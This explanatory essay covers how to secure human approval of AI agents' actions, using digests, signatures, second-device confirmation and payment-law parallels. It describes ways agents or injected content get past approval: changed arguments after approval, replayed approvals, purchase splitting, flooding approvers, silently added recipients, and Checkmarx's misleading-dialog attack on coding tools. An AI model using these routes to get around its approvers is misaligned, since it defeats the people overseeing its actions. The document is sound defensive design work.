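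More recently, Bozzolan, Calzavara and colleagues analyzed the source code of about 1,200 Django and Flask applications in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), because tests from outside reveal little about how a server manages sessions. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) tested programs written by language models. The researchers confirmed CSRF flaws with forms on a separate page. They also had an AI agent suggest further weaknesses, which they checked by hand.

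None of these studies tested an approval page for agents, so their detection rates don't apply to such pages. The developer's task is easier in one respect because she already knows which four endpoints matter and where the server stores the results.

### Forgeries that the matrix misses

If every case gives the expected result, the server refuses forged requests at the endpoints, version and configuration tested. A forged request sent from the approval page itself can still succeed, either through injected code or through client-side CSRF, in which the page's own script builds a request from values in a link.

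Khodayari and Pellegrino, in *JAW*, looked for client-side CSRF in 106 web applications and found 12,701 requests that an attacker could influence, in 87 of them. They built working attacks from 203 of the requests, against seven applications. The study doesn't show how many of the other requests are dangerous, but the problem is clearly not rare. To test for it, the developer can open the approval page through links with unexpected values in each parameter and click nothing. The test fails if the page sends any request that could change something.

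The matrix also depends on the agent being unable to obtain the approver's credentials. A tester can check this by using the tools the agent can run without review to try to reach the session cookie, the client's secret and port 4100.

Like the marker tests, the forgery tests need a short run on the production server, because a proxy in front of it may change the Host header or remove other headers. The developer should send at least the 16 single-fault cases through the real proxy, using a pending request for the stand-in tool. If the proxy removes the Origin header, the 4 valid requests will also fail there, and she should fix the proxy's settings instead of loosening the server's rule.

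## What payment confirmation shows about tying a decision to an action

Even if the developer's approval page passes every marker and forgery test, and she intentionally clicks Approve on request 42, the wrong command can still run. The page may have shown her only part of the command, or the command may have changed between her click and its execution.

Banks face the same two problems, because malware on a customer's computer can display one payee and send the bank another. They respond by tying each confirmation to the details of one payment.

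### Dynamic linking in payment law

EU law calls this dynamic linking. It applies to remote payments that need strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the resulting code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The bank may accept a code only once, and it must protect the information on the payer's screen throughout the process.

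The law doesn't require a particular technology. Its recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) allow one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs. According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

The exceptions are also useful to designers of approval pages. A bank may skip strong authentication for a payee on the customer's trusted list, but the customer must authenticate strongly to create or change that list. The same rule suits an agent's allowlist. Banks may also skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, but only until the skipped payments total more than €100 or there have been more than five in a row. An agent program that lets small purchases through without approval needs a similar running limit, or the agent could split a large purchase into small ones.

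OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* turns the same ideas into advice for developers. The user should see and check the significant transaction data, which the server should generate. Any later change to that data should cancel the authorization. Just before execution, a final check should confirm that the user authorized this particular transaction. OWASP also recommends making approval look different from signing in, so that a fake sign-in prompt can't trick someone into authorizing a payment.

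### A digest of the whole action

An amount and a payee identify most of what matters in a payment. A shell command has no such short list, since any option can change its effect, so the approval has to cover all of it. A digest makes this practical. It is a short value that a hash function calculates from some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same digest. For request 42, the server calculates

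h = SHA-256(C(tool, arguments, target, expiry, one-time value)),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and C writes the record in one fixed form. The fixed form is necessary because two programs can write the same JSON with its fields in a different order, which would change the digest. The one-time value is random, so two otherwise identical deployments have different digests.

The server then handles the request as follows:

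1. It stores the record and builds the approval page from it.
2. When the developer clicks Approve, her browser sends the id, the decision and h. The action itself stays on the server, as on Cloudflare's consent page.
3. The server recalculates the digest from the stored record. If it differs from h, the record changed while she was reading, and the server rejects the click.
4. The server stores a signature over the id, the word "approve" and h.
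5. Just before execution, it calculates the digest of the action that is about to run and checks it against the signed one. It also checks the expiry time and whether anyone has used the approval before.
6. It marks the approval as used and runs the stored action.

Suppose she approves the deployment of version 2.4.1 at 14:00, and the approval expires at 14:10. A colleague then merges another change, and the agent resumes the task with version 2.5.0.

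| What the agent program tries to run | Digest matches? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.5.0 at 14:03 | No | The server refuses and creates request 43 |
| Version 2.4.1 at 14:04 | Yes | The deployment runs |
| Version 2.4.1 again at 14:05 | Yes | The server refuses, because the approval is used |

If the agent had first tried version 2.4.1 at 14:11, the server would have refused that too. The developer had reviewed one version and the agent was about to deploy another, even though nobody attacked the system in this example.

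*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that works in much the same way. If the agent resubmits a call with different arguments, the gateway returns a conflict error code and runs nothing. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, has single-use permits that must match the exact operation and arguments. A permit counts as used even if the tool fails. This rule is sensible for deployments, because a deployment that fails halfway may already have changed the server, and the developer should check the server before trying again.

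The digest contains no secret, so a program that can write to the server's database could change the command and calculate a matching digest. This is why step 4 adds a signature. As with the approver's credentials, the agent must not be able to read the signing key.

### What current agent software does

Kodathala and colleagues tested how common agent software ties approvals to actions. They audited ten runtimes, some with more than one approval mechanism, and could measure this binding in eight mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. The OpenAI software kit rejected a resumed run whose arguments had changed. The LangGraph runtime executed whatever arguments the saved state contained when the run resumed.

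Five mechanisms also ran an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier saved state, because the approval had no one-time value or expiry of its own. The tests covered each runtime's standard approval feature, and a developer can add the missing checks around it.

Even in a correct design, two parts of the system can compute different digests for the same action. Microsoft's agent toolkit, which the researchers rated the strongest outside design they tested, writes decimal numbers in Python's format. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another language. This fault blocks valid approvals and doesn't let changed ones through, but frequent false refusals could lead a team to turn the check off.

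### Files and names that change behind the command

The payment analogy is weakest where a command refers to something outside itself. If the developer approves a command that runs a deployment script, the digest covers the script's name but not its contents, so someone can edit the script afterwards and the command still matches. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) addresses a further gap, where the named file stays the same but other files it refers to have changed. The paper extends the binding to those files. It also describes work by Zhu and Wang, who tie permission for an agent's skill to everything the skill depends on and recheck all of it when the skill is used.

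A developer can get part of this benefit with little work by tying each approval to something that can't change. A branch name or a label such as "latest" can point to different code an hour later, but a commit identifier always refers to the same code. The server can replace the name with the identifier before it calculates the digest, and show the approver both. It can also resolve file paths first, so that the approver sees which file the command will use.

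No digest can cover every effect of an action. A deployment that would succeed on Monday can break the shop on Tuesday if the production database has changed. A short expiry time reduces this risk, but it is awkward for requests that may wait days for a manager.

### Showing the whole action

A digest proves which action the developer approved, but not that she saw it. If the page shows only the first line of a command, her approval still covers every line. Showing the action accurately therefore requires separate rules, the most important being that the page builds its text from the stored record, never from the agent's description.

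Kodathala and colleagues designed their approval card so that two different actions never look the same:

- It puts text values in quotation marks, so the word "true" looks different from the setting true.
- It replaces invisible characters with visible codes.
- It lists every recipient, account, address and file path in the title.
- It keeps argument names in a separate section, where they can't pass for the card's own labels.
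- It collapses the agent's explanation and marks it as untrusted.

The card shortens long values, but it labels them as shortened and offers a control to expand them. PraisonAI's suggested 200-character limit had no such control. It is safer for the server to reject a command that is too long to display than to cut its text.

In one example, a user asked for a report to go to one person, and the agent added a second recipient without mentioning it. All 15 language models used as approvers approved the action when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card. Across the wider set of cases, the card raised the share of harmful actions that the models caught from 30% to 98%. It also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The results show that the card contained the necessary information,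 but not that a tired person would read it.

### Confirmation on a second device

A digest doesn't help if an injected script shows the developer a false command. A second device gives her another place to check the command. The FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) describes the principle. The service sends the user its own copy of the transaction details and collects a response for that one transaction.

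In the running example, the server would send request 42 to the developer's phone, which would display the stored command. After she scanned her fingerprint, the phone would sign the digest with a passkey, a cryptographic key stored only on the phone. The server would not run the command without that signature. Code in the laptop's page could still display a harmless command, but the developer would see the real one on her phone.

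This works only if she reads what the phone shows. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) analyses a protocol of this type mathematically. If she compares the details, an attacker has to compromise both devices. If she confirms without comparing, an attacker who controls the first device can alter a transaction that she started. She is still protected against stolen passwords, phishing and a compromised second device.

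The page on the phone also has to be free of XSS. A passkey signs a value without displaying it, so the developer depends on the page to describe the action accurately. Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with a program that proves properties of security protocols, and the claim that the user saw the action she signed holds only if the card shown on the page matches that action. Serving the phone's page from a separate origin, with very little code, makes that assumption more plausible.

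It also matters who writes the approval message. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* shows how an agent can wait while a sign-in service sends a notification to a person's phone. In its sample code, the application writes the message, which asks whether to call a tool and includes a single property. A developer who copied that pattern for shell commands would ask people to approve actions while showing them very little detail, and a hijacked application could write a false message.

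A second device has other drawbacks. Approvers have to register a phone, carry it and replace it when it breaks, and a long command is hard to read on a small screen. The agent must not be able to register its own phone. OWASP recommends requiring approval from the current device for any change of device, so the team has to design a safe procedure for lost phones. If the developer opens the approval page on the phone used for confirmation, most of the separation between the page and the confirmation is lost. The EU regulation requires extra safeguards when one device serves both purposes, including a separate secure environment for the software.

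The benefit of a second device is also uncertain. In the experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, it added no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own computer. But that comparison assumes the local display is trustworthy, and a second device is mainly useful when it isn't. Even with a phone as the second device, an agent that flooded a simulated approver with requests got a harmful action approved 45% to 60% of the time.

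A well-isolated approval page is probably enough for most file edits. Phone confirmation makes more sense for production deployments and payments, where mistakes do more harm and requests are rare enough for people to read each one.

### Whether people notice altered details

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008), AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied confirmation on a second device in online banking. Participants played customers of a simulated bank. For each transfer, the bank sent a text message with the payment details and a code, and the participant copied the code to the computer to confirm. In some transfers, the researchers changed the destination account number, so the message showed a different account from the one the participant intended.

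iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error* reports that 21% of the changes succeeded when five or more digits differed, and 61% when only one did. Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010), in *Display Security for Online Transactions*, give the same percentages but describe the larger change as half the digits. They conclude that people can't reliably check long strings, and they expect international account numbers of up to 30 digits to make the task harder.

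One proposal was to have the phone photograph the computer screen, read the text and check it against the bank's message. In a trial with 12 people, the phone converted the picture into usable text in 49 of 60 attempts, or 82%. Cameras have improved since, and software that already has both records can compare them without a camera.

People did much better in a later experiment, the preliminary user study in *IntegriScreen* (2020). They filled in payment forms while a phone application monitored the screen, and they detected 51 of 56 simulated changes (91%) without any training in what to look for. However, the application warned them about some of the changes, so the difference from 2008 is weak evidence that people have become more careful.

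These rates don't transfer directly to commands. A bank customer knows which account she meant to pay, whereas a developer first sees the agent's command on the approval page and can compare it only with her memory of the task. A command may also be many times longer than an account number. But words such as "production" and "delete" mean something to her, unlike a changed digit in an account number. The participants were also playing a role with no money of their own at stake. A developer may be more careful, though perhaps less so after many approvals in a day.

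The experiments support having software make the exact comparisons. Software already uses the digest to check that the approved action is the one that runs. The page could also highlight what has changed since the last deployment, such as the version and the target, so that the developer has a shorter, more meaningful text to judge.

Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, object to making people process the same information twice. They studied a scheme in which the customer enters the critical details on a trusted device instead. For a risky deployment, the phone could ask the developer to type the target server's name before it shows the command. If it asked afterwards, she could copy the name from the screen.

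Some friction seems to help. *When Friction Helps* (2026) compared manual confirmation of blockchain transactions with full automation and found better decisions with confirmation. It tested only those two extremes, so it doesn't show how much friction is best. The paper suggests testing light confirmation for routine transactions and full dialogs for unusual or valuable ones.

According to speakers quoted in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), card payments with strong authentication have about half the fraud rate of those without it, though other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. The speakers also say that about 70% of fraud volume in credit transfers now comes from customers who were tricked into authorizing the payment themselves. Tying the code to the payment doesn't prevent this, because the amount and payee are exactly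 what the customer confirmed. Similarly, an approver can see the correct command and still approve it because they believe a false reason for running it.

New EU rules partly address this by checking the payee's name against the account. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on October 29 and that Parliament had still to vote in mid-November. An approval server could similarly look up the target's address in the company's own server list and show "production web shop" beside the address, whatever the agent calls the target.

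### The dispute over misleading dialogs

In 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx reported that approval dialogs in coding tools could make a dangerous action look harmless. They demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*. Anthropic acknowledged the reports in August 2025 and classed them as informational. Microsoft acknowledged a report in October and later closed it without a fix because the behaviour didn't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

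The researchers treat the problem as a security flaw because the dialog is a safeguard. OWASP recommends human approval as a defence against prompt injection, and coding tools often have few other defences. If outside text can change what the dialog appears to show, the safeguard fails in the situation it was meant for.

The article gives the companies' classifications but little of their reasoning. One argument for their position is that the attack works only if the agent reads hostile material and the user approves the result, so no technical barrier fails without her consent. A vendor also can't promise that everything a model writes will be true. If every misleading explanation counted as a vulnerability, the category would have no clear limit.

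That argument is reasonable when a false explanation appears beside a complete and accurate command. It is much weaker when the dialog hides or alters part of the command, because people can't consent to something the program didn't show them. Such a fault is also repeatable, and a developer can fix it without improving the model. Checkmarx's advice includes ordinary software changes such as making dialogs clearer, sanitizing Markdown, and using system functions that keep commands separate from their arguments.

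If a vendor classifies a report as informational, it may never issue an advisory or a fixed version, so a company that relies on vulnerability databases may not learn of the problem. The company can still run its own check of the dialog with long, harmless commands.
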